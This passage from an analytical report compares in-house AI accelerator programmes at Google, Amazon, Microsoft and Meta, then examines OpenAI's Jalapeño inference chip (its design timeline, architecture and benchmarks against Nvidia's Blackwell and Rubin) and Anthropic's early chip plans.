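HBM bandwidth rises 4.5-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500. Meta also claims 25 times the arithmetic speed, but this compares 8-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one, so part of the gain comes from the change of format.

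Meta says it can release a new chip about every six months, although a chip often takes two years to reach production and workloads may change in that time. At those rates, it needs about four chips in progress at once. It manages this by building the chips from separate dies that it can replace one at a time, and by using the same racks and network for MTIA 400, 450 and 500. Each release, like Nvidia's Ultra versions, is therefore a smaller step than a new accelerator.

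Meta's newest chips are still unproven. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that another MTIA chip was about to enter production. In mid-September Meta was still testing MTIA 450, code-named Arke, for deployment in 2027, according to *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026). Meta's good results so far come from recommendation models, and it has published no comparable results for large language models in production.

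Broadcom is Meta's design partner. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) reports that Meta will keep buying from other chipmakers and had recently announced deals worth billions of dollars.

### Why the outcomes differed

The table applies the six tests after a few basic facts about each programme.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
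| Started | 2013 | 2015, with Annapurna | 2019, reportedly | By 2020 |
| First chip in service | TPU, 2015 | Inferentia, 2019 | Maia 100, 2024, with disputed use | MTIA 100, in limited use |
| Generations completed | Seven by 2025; eighth announced in 2026 | Two of Inferentia, three of Trainium | Two | Three |
| Design partner | Broadcom | Mostly its own team | Marvell, reportedly | Broadcom |
| Present scale | About 3 million chips in 2026, by analysts' estimates | Over 1 million Trainium2 expected by end of 2025 | No total published | Hundreds of thousands |
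| 1. Shipped? | Yes | Yes | Yes, Maia 200 | Yes |
| 2. Late? | No public date for first TPU | Trainium by ten months, later chips on time | Maia 200 by at least six months against internal plan | Too early for the newest chips |
| 3. Compared with vendor chips? | First TPU far ahead | Early chips weak, later ones stronger | Maia 100 behind, Maia 200 close on bandwidth | First chip mediocre, MTIA 2i cheaper for recommendations |
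| 4. Saved money? | Almost certainly | Probably | Too early | Probably |
| 5. Next generation? | Yes | Trainium4 in 2027 | Maia 300 in 2027 | MTIA 450 and 500 in 2027 |
| 6. Kept buying from Nvidia? | Yes | Yes, 2 million more GPUs | Yes | Yes |

The strongest evidence links a chip's success to how well it suited the models in use when it arrived. Google measured the TPU's advantage on the networks that made up nearly all its inference work, and Meta measured MTIA 2i's on its recommendation models. Meta's first chip did badly on the larger models it was supposed to run. Maia 100 may have had a similar problem, but that explanation depends on The Information's report. A stable workload helps, and so does fast development, which leaves less time for models to change. Google built its first chip in 15 months, while Microsoft took about four years to announce Maia 100.

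Volume explains the differences between the companies less well. Microsoft bought more Hopper GPUs in 2024 than any of the others, yet it had made the least progress with its own chips. High volume helps a company recover the cost of a good design, but it does not improve a bad one. The number of its own chips a company has installed is also a poor explanation, because companies install more of a chip once it works well.

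Losing staff probably contributed to Maia 200's delay, though the only evidence is one press report, which also names other causes. Google also lost important people: Jonathan Ross, who worked on the first TPU, left to found Groq, and other TPU engineers later went to OpenAI. But Google had a large enough team and enough finished designs to carry on. Annapurna's experience with earlier chips may have helped Amazon in the same way, but nobody has measured the effect.

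There is no clear link between using a design partner and a programme's success. Google and Meta work with Broadcom, Amazon does most of its design itself, and all three have useful chips. A partner cannot stop a customer from changing the specification, and Microsoft was late despite reportedly having a partner.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each continued after a weak first AI chip and later produced a better one. That persistence was necessary but does not guarantee success, since Intel released three generations of Gaudi without finding enough buyers. Amazon and Meta also had demand for their improved chips, because Meta could move its own recommendation models to MTIA 2i and Amazon had invested in a company that needed hundreds of thousands of Trainium chips.

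## OpenAI's Jalapeño and the nine-month claim

OpenAI and Broadcom, its design partner, took nine months to get Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference chip, from initial design to tape-out. In August 2026 the first samples outperformed every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that Shan and colleagues had been able to test on several leading open models. Jalapeño is the best evidence against two common beliefs in the industry, that custom chips take years and that a company's first one is worse than the vendors' chips. But in early December OpenAI had still not announced that any Jalapeño was doing regular work, and most of the chips were a year away.

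### Where the nine months begin and end

When OpenAI announced the chip in June 2026, it said it believed the development cycle was the fastest ever for an advanced high-performance chip. One line of the announcement gives nine months "from design to production", but the fuller account ends the nine months at tape-out, before the factory had made a sample.

Other figures have been quoted. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, a podcast interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, Lorica (2026) mentions having heard 16, 19 and nine months. The 16 months run from the first hiring to tape-out, but Lorica did not say what the 19 months cover. Shan and colleagues describe the August results as coming nine months "into the program", but they mean nine months after tape-out.

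The table assumes that "the middle of 2024", when work began, means July.

| Milestone | Date | Months since hiring began |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring | Mid-2024 | 0 |
| Initial design begins | About February 2025 | 7 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| First silicon | About May 2026 | 22 |
| Public announcement | June 2026 | 23 |
| Benchmark results; B0 stepping in the factory | August 2026 | 25 |
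| First deployment (planned) | End of 2026 | 29 |
| Most of the output (planned) | End of 2027 | 41 |

I got the February date by counting back nine months from tape-out. It fits 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), which reports that OpenAI began using its GPT-4o model on the chip's design in early 2025. The nine months therefore probably start when engineers began writing RTL, after about seven months of hiring and architecture work. Counting from the same February, the wait for most of the chips is 34 months.

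OpenAI designed Jalapeño in about half the usual 18 to 24 months. The gap is smaller when measured from when the team was formed, since OpenAI taped out the chip after 16 months and Tesla taped out its first inference chip after 18. But Jalapeño was much harder to design and uses a far newer manufacturing process.

OpenAI has saved little time since tape-out. It expects most of its output about 25 months after tape-out, while the illustrative calendar allowed 22 months to full volume without a respin and 31 with one. The B0 stepping accounts for some of the wait. Shan and colleagues report that B0 does roughly 25% more work per watt than A0, and the A0 samples already ran whole models, so OpenAI seems to have used the respin to improve a working chip. If OpenAI ships B0, Jalapeño will still not count as a first-silicon success under the definition in Siemens' surveys.

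### How the chip works

TSMC makes Jalapeño's single compute die on a 3-nanometre process, and the die is about as large as a lithography machine can print. The B0 version has about three-quarters of the peak 4-bit arithmetic rate of one compute die in Nvidia's Rubin, and is rated at 700 watts, compared with 900 to 1,150 watts for the Rubin die. At Rubin's lower power setting, the two have about the same peak arithmetic rate per watt.

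The larger difference is how data reaches the multipliers. In a GPU, every core can reach all the memory through a shared system, and each request takes a long time. Programmers hide the delay by giving each core plenty of other work, which is hard when the chip is serving only a few users. OpenAI divided Jalapeño's cores and HBM into slices and gave each group of cores a short path to the HBM in its own slice. Weights and key-value caches stay in place. A dedicated network combines the partial results from different slices, and a second, general network carries everything else.

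OpenAI also gave each core a cache, which the hardware fills automatically. Most accelerators instead have SRAM that software must manage. The cache avoids some fixed delays, but the chip has to fetch data before the core asks for it, and if the data arrives late, the multipliers sit idle. TechInsights notes that the cache makes timing less predictable. To address this, OpenAI has Codex, its AI coding tool, search for kernels that fetch data at the right moment.

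A rack holds 128 of the chips, and OpenAI can link 16 racks into a group of 2,048. Shan and colleagues estimate that this network accounts for only about 10% of the system's cost. They consider it a small expense in case future models have 10 to 20 trillion weights and must be spread over many chips.

### What shortened the work

OpenAI attributes its speed to close work between its hardware and software teams, to Broadcom's experience in turning designs into chips, and to its own AI models. Nobody has published how many months each saved.

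Broadcom helped in the stages where a new team has most to learn, including by supplying the logic it reuses across customers' chips. OpenAI's team also had experience, since it included former TPU engineers. Shan and colleagues also mention that OpenAI spent heavily and made pragmatic design decisions.

The AI models' best-documented contribution is to the arithmetic circuits. According to 凤凰网's summary of examples that OpenAI published in November 2026, the models redesigned one multiplier to take up about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. They also made an adder about 15% smaller without slowing it down. OpenAI estimates that the changes together cut the area of the logic cells by about 10% in the matrix units and about 13% in the vector units, which handle other arithmetic. Tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. In August, Shan and colleagues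 had reported an 8% reduction for the vector units, perhaps because OpenAI was then measuring the area differently.

A matrix unit that is 10% smaller lets designers fit 11% more of them into the same space. That gain in area is useful, but it is little evidence of a shorter schedule. The evidence for that is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped engineers explore possible designs and shortened the loop of changing, measuring and verifying a design. According to All About Circuits, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the extent to which the models compressed the timeline "was very surprising to us".

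OpenAI has not compared its team with a similar one working without the models, and such a comparison would be hard to arrange. GPT-4o was also a weak model by the standards of late 2026, although OpenAI presumably switched to better ones during the project. Broadcom's existing blocks and the team's experience probably saved at least as much time as AI did on this first chip, though AI may well matter more on the second.

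### AI in other chip projects

OpenAI's work with AMD is better evidence that AI can speed up part of the design. AMD's engineers had already optimised the important blocks of their next flagship GPU. OpenAI's models then rewrote the RTL and improved some blocks by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. This was about a year's normal progress in under five months (also reported in Ferreira, 2026, *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*). According to 凤凰网, AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and is keeping others for later versions. The improvement on blocks from a future AMD processor was less than 10%.

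The 14% is the best result rather than the average, and improving a finished block is easier than designing a chip. But AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes shows that its engineers trusted them. AMD is also a dedicated chip vendor. In-house programmes cannot count on AI to give them a lead, because the vendors they are trying to catch can use the same tools.

Designing a whole processor with AI is at an earlier stage. The start-up Verkor.io says an AI agent designed all of its VerCore, a processor core based on the open RISC-V instruction set. daily.dev, summarising an article in IEEE Spectrum, compares the core's speed to that of an Intel Celeron from about 2011. Verkor has tested the core in simulation but has not had it manufactured. The company found that its agent sometimes pursued debugging ideas that a human engineer would have dropped, and that the computing power needed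 grew faster than the complexity of the design. It estimates that a production-ready version would still take five to ten experts. OpenAI has also had a model design a RISC-V core from a specification, to test how well its models can handle a design from beginning to end.

AI does not speed up wafer processing or stress tests, and a company still has to find packaging capacity and HBM. If AI had cut Jalapeño's nine months of design to three, the wait from first hiring to most of the output would have fallen from 41 months to 35, or by about 15%.

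AI could save factory time indirectly by finding faults that would otherwise cause a respin, but there is little sign of this so far. In the 2026 Siemens survey, most participants already used AI in verification, yet the rate of first-silicon success had fallen again.

### The tests against Blackwell

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark for serving language models. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. OpenAI ran its own open-weight model, GPT-OSS, and two large Chinese ones, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. It compared the results with those of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which use Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

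| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 670B | Kimi K2.5 1T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens a second per kilowatt, Jalapeño | 85,448 | 19,641 | 18,195 |
| Peak tokens a second per kilowatt, Nvidia | 44,960 | 11,781 | 11,862 |
| Shortest time for a whole request, Jalapeño (seconds) | 1.03 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Shortest time for a whole request, Nvidia (seconds) | 1.80 | 5.99 | 5.31 |
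| Fastest output for one user, Jalapeño (tokens a second) | 1,459 | 700 | 694 |
| Fastest output for one user, Nvidia (tokens a second) | 535 | 169 | 182 |

Jalapeño therefore did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput, and its minimum response times were 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter.

OpenAI calculated the work per watt from each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200's GPU and 1,400 for the GB300's. Multiplying by these ratings gives the work per chip, and Jalapeño's results look less impressive on that measure. It did 11% more than a GB200 GPU on GPT-OSS, but 17% less than a GB300 GPU on DeepSeek R1 and 23% less on Kimi K2.5. These are still good results for a chip with one large die, since each of those GPUs has two. Jalapeño's advantage is largest for a company short of electricity, as OpenAI is.

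The rated figures may understate Jalapeño's efficiency, since it drew no more than 550 watts in these tests, but Nvidia's GPUs may also have run below their ratings.

OpenAI also advertises much larger ratios, including 104 times the throughput on DeepSeek R1 at the GB300's fastest speed for a single user. At that speed, the GB300 produces only 118 tokens a second per kilowatt, about 1% of its peak, because it is serving very few users. The comparison is made at the limit of the GB300's range but well within Jalapeño's. The larger ratios matter for products that need very fast answers, such as coding agents that take many steps in a row. For ordinary use, the 1.5 to 1.9 times ratio is a better guide.

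The numbers come from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models scored as well on a mathematics test when running on Jalapeño as they do on Nvidia's chips, but they did not run the full set of benchmarks. They would have preferred AgentX, their newer benchmark, because its long conversations with many turns put more strain on the software that routes requests and reuses cached results. Nvidia and AMD had by then published results on newer and larger models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. OpenAI says Jalapeño's lead was wider on OpenAI's own frontier models but gave no figures.

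### Can the software keep up?

TechInsights considers the maturity of Jalapeño's software a weak point, but Shan and colleagues call it "already proven" and expect hardware production and data-centre operations to be harder from now on. The two assessments may partly cover different things, because writing fast kernels is only one part of running a service for millions of people.

OpenAI has good evidence on kernels. Its team used Codex to bring the three benchmark models to high performance within two months, although none of them had been in the chip's original production plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as its experts' kernels. The speedup for the whole model is smaller. If those parts had taken up half of the running time, making them 1.8 times as fast would make the model about 29% faster.

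The work also moved quickly. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some speeds in less than two weeks. The team took eight days to go from splitting a model across eight chips to splitting it across 32. These results weaken the argument that a new chip's lack of kernels is a reason to buy from Nvidia. But laboratory benchmarks do not test how the system handles failed chips or sudden changes in traffic.

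### The comparison with Rubin

Jalapeño will arrive in volume in 2027, so Blackwell is the wrong chip to compare it with. In June, Tom's Hardware noted that it was still unknown how Jalapeño compared with Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI400 series. Shan and colleagues compared OpenAI's results with Nvidia's July results for Rubin, because Rubin taped out a month before Jalapeño and also uses HBM4.

Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Nvidia's hardware, but almost the same output per dollar. Nvidia's results relied on speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one reading of its weights. Jalapeño did not use this technique, which Shan and colleagues estimate reduces the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

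If speculative decoding worked equally well on Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip would produce at least three times as many tokens per dollar as Rubin did. That is probably too optimistic, because the technique works by reducing how often the chip reads the model's weights, and it helps less when a large batch of users already shares each reading. But even a 50% gain would put Jalapeño clearly ahead of those July results.

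Rubin will improve too, since its software was also immature in July. Nvidia plans to have Rubin Ultra on sale by the end of 2027, 16 months after OpenAI published its results. If the work per dollar of vendors' chips doubles every two years, as the earlier cost calculations assumed, it will grow by a factor of about 1.6 in those 16 months. A Jalapeño that had only matched Rubin in August 2026 would then do about 63% as much work per dollar as the newest vendor chip. OpenAI could make up the difference with speculative decoding and the B0 stepping, but it still has to deliver those improvements, and vendors' progress during a long delay would cancel them out.

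### Deployment so far

OpenAI has kept to its plan to start deployment by the end of 2026, but the first installation will be small. In August it told Axios to expect a limited number of systems this year and more in 2027. Shan and colleagues reported that OpenAI was collecting reliability data with data-centre partners through January, and that its next goal was 100 megawatts of chips.

In December The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was discussing a site with about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. OpenAI would lease the data centre from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. 新浪财经's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also discussing other sites, and that large shipments of the chip would begin only at the end of 2027.

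A rack of 128 chips and its companion rack of ordinary processors together draw about 160 kilowatts in use. The site would hold about 240,000 chips if all 300 megawatts went to racks, or about 200,000 if a sixth went to cooling and other overheads. Either number is several times the 41,700 needed to break even in the earlier example, so one such site could plausibly repay the development cost.

Financing costs could reduce the saving. 新浪财经 reports that SB Energy was seeking to borrow billions of dollars for the data centre and that lenders were discussing interest rates in the high teens, a sign of how risky they consider the deal. At 17%, every $1 billion borrowed would cost $170 million a year in interest, some of which OpenAI would presumably pay through its rent.

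OpenAI is targeting 10 gigawatts of custom chips by 2029, equal to 33 sites like SB Energy's, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Later generations will probably provide much of that capacity, since the second is well into development and OpenAI has begun planning a third.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips. This seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that it has none to spare for others. Microsoft may be buying them to run OpenAI's models in its own data centres, which would fit OpenAI's description of Microsoft as a deployment partner.

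OpenAI will keep buying from Nvidia and others for both inference and training, so Jalapeño will add to its supply rather than replace its GPUs. TechInsights mentions a partnership with Nvidia that may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. TechInsights expects OpenAI to leave existing models on their current hardware, because business customers build products around a particular model and want it to stay available. New models and the most heavily used ones would go to Jalapeño. Having its own chip should also help OpenAI negotiate with Nvidia.

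### Anthropic's plan

On 5 August 2026, six weeks after OpenAI announced Jalapeño, Anthropic confirmed its own chip plans. It intends to design the chips and the models together, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) describes the product as an inference chip. The Information later reported that the chips would help train Claude as well as run it, according to a summary in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026).

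That report put the chip team at 15 people in November and said that Claude was already speeding up their work. An investor commentary quoted by 24/7 Wall St. cited this as evidence that a chip now needs only 15 people. The team has not produced a chip, so it is much too early to say that. The illustrative budget for a large accelerator assumed 250 hardware engineers. A design partner and AI could reduce that number a lot, but Anthropic is still hiring.

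Anthropic's job advertisement suggests that the company understands how difficult it is to develop a chip. 卜 reports in *Anthropic确认组建自研AI芯片团队，采用“多芯片”策略支撑Claude扩张* that it asked for engineers who had personally taken chips through tape-out and into production, had realistic expectations about schedules, and could make important decisions without the support of a large organisation. The pay was $320,000 to $485,000 a year.

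Anthropic has not published a schedule. If it worked as fast as OpenAI, counting from August 2026, it would tape out around December 2027, begin deployment around January 2029 and receive most of its chips around the start of 2030.
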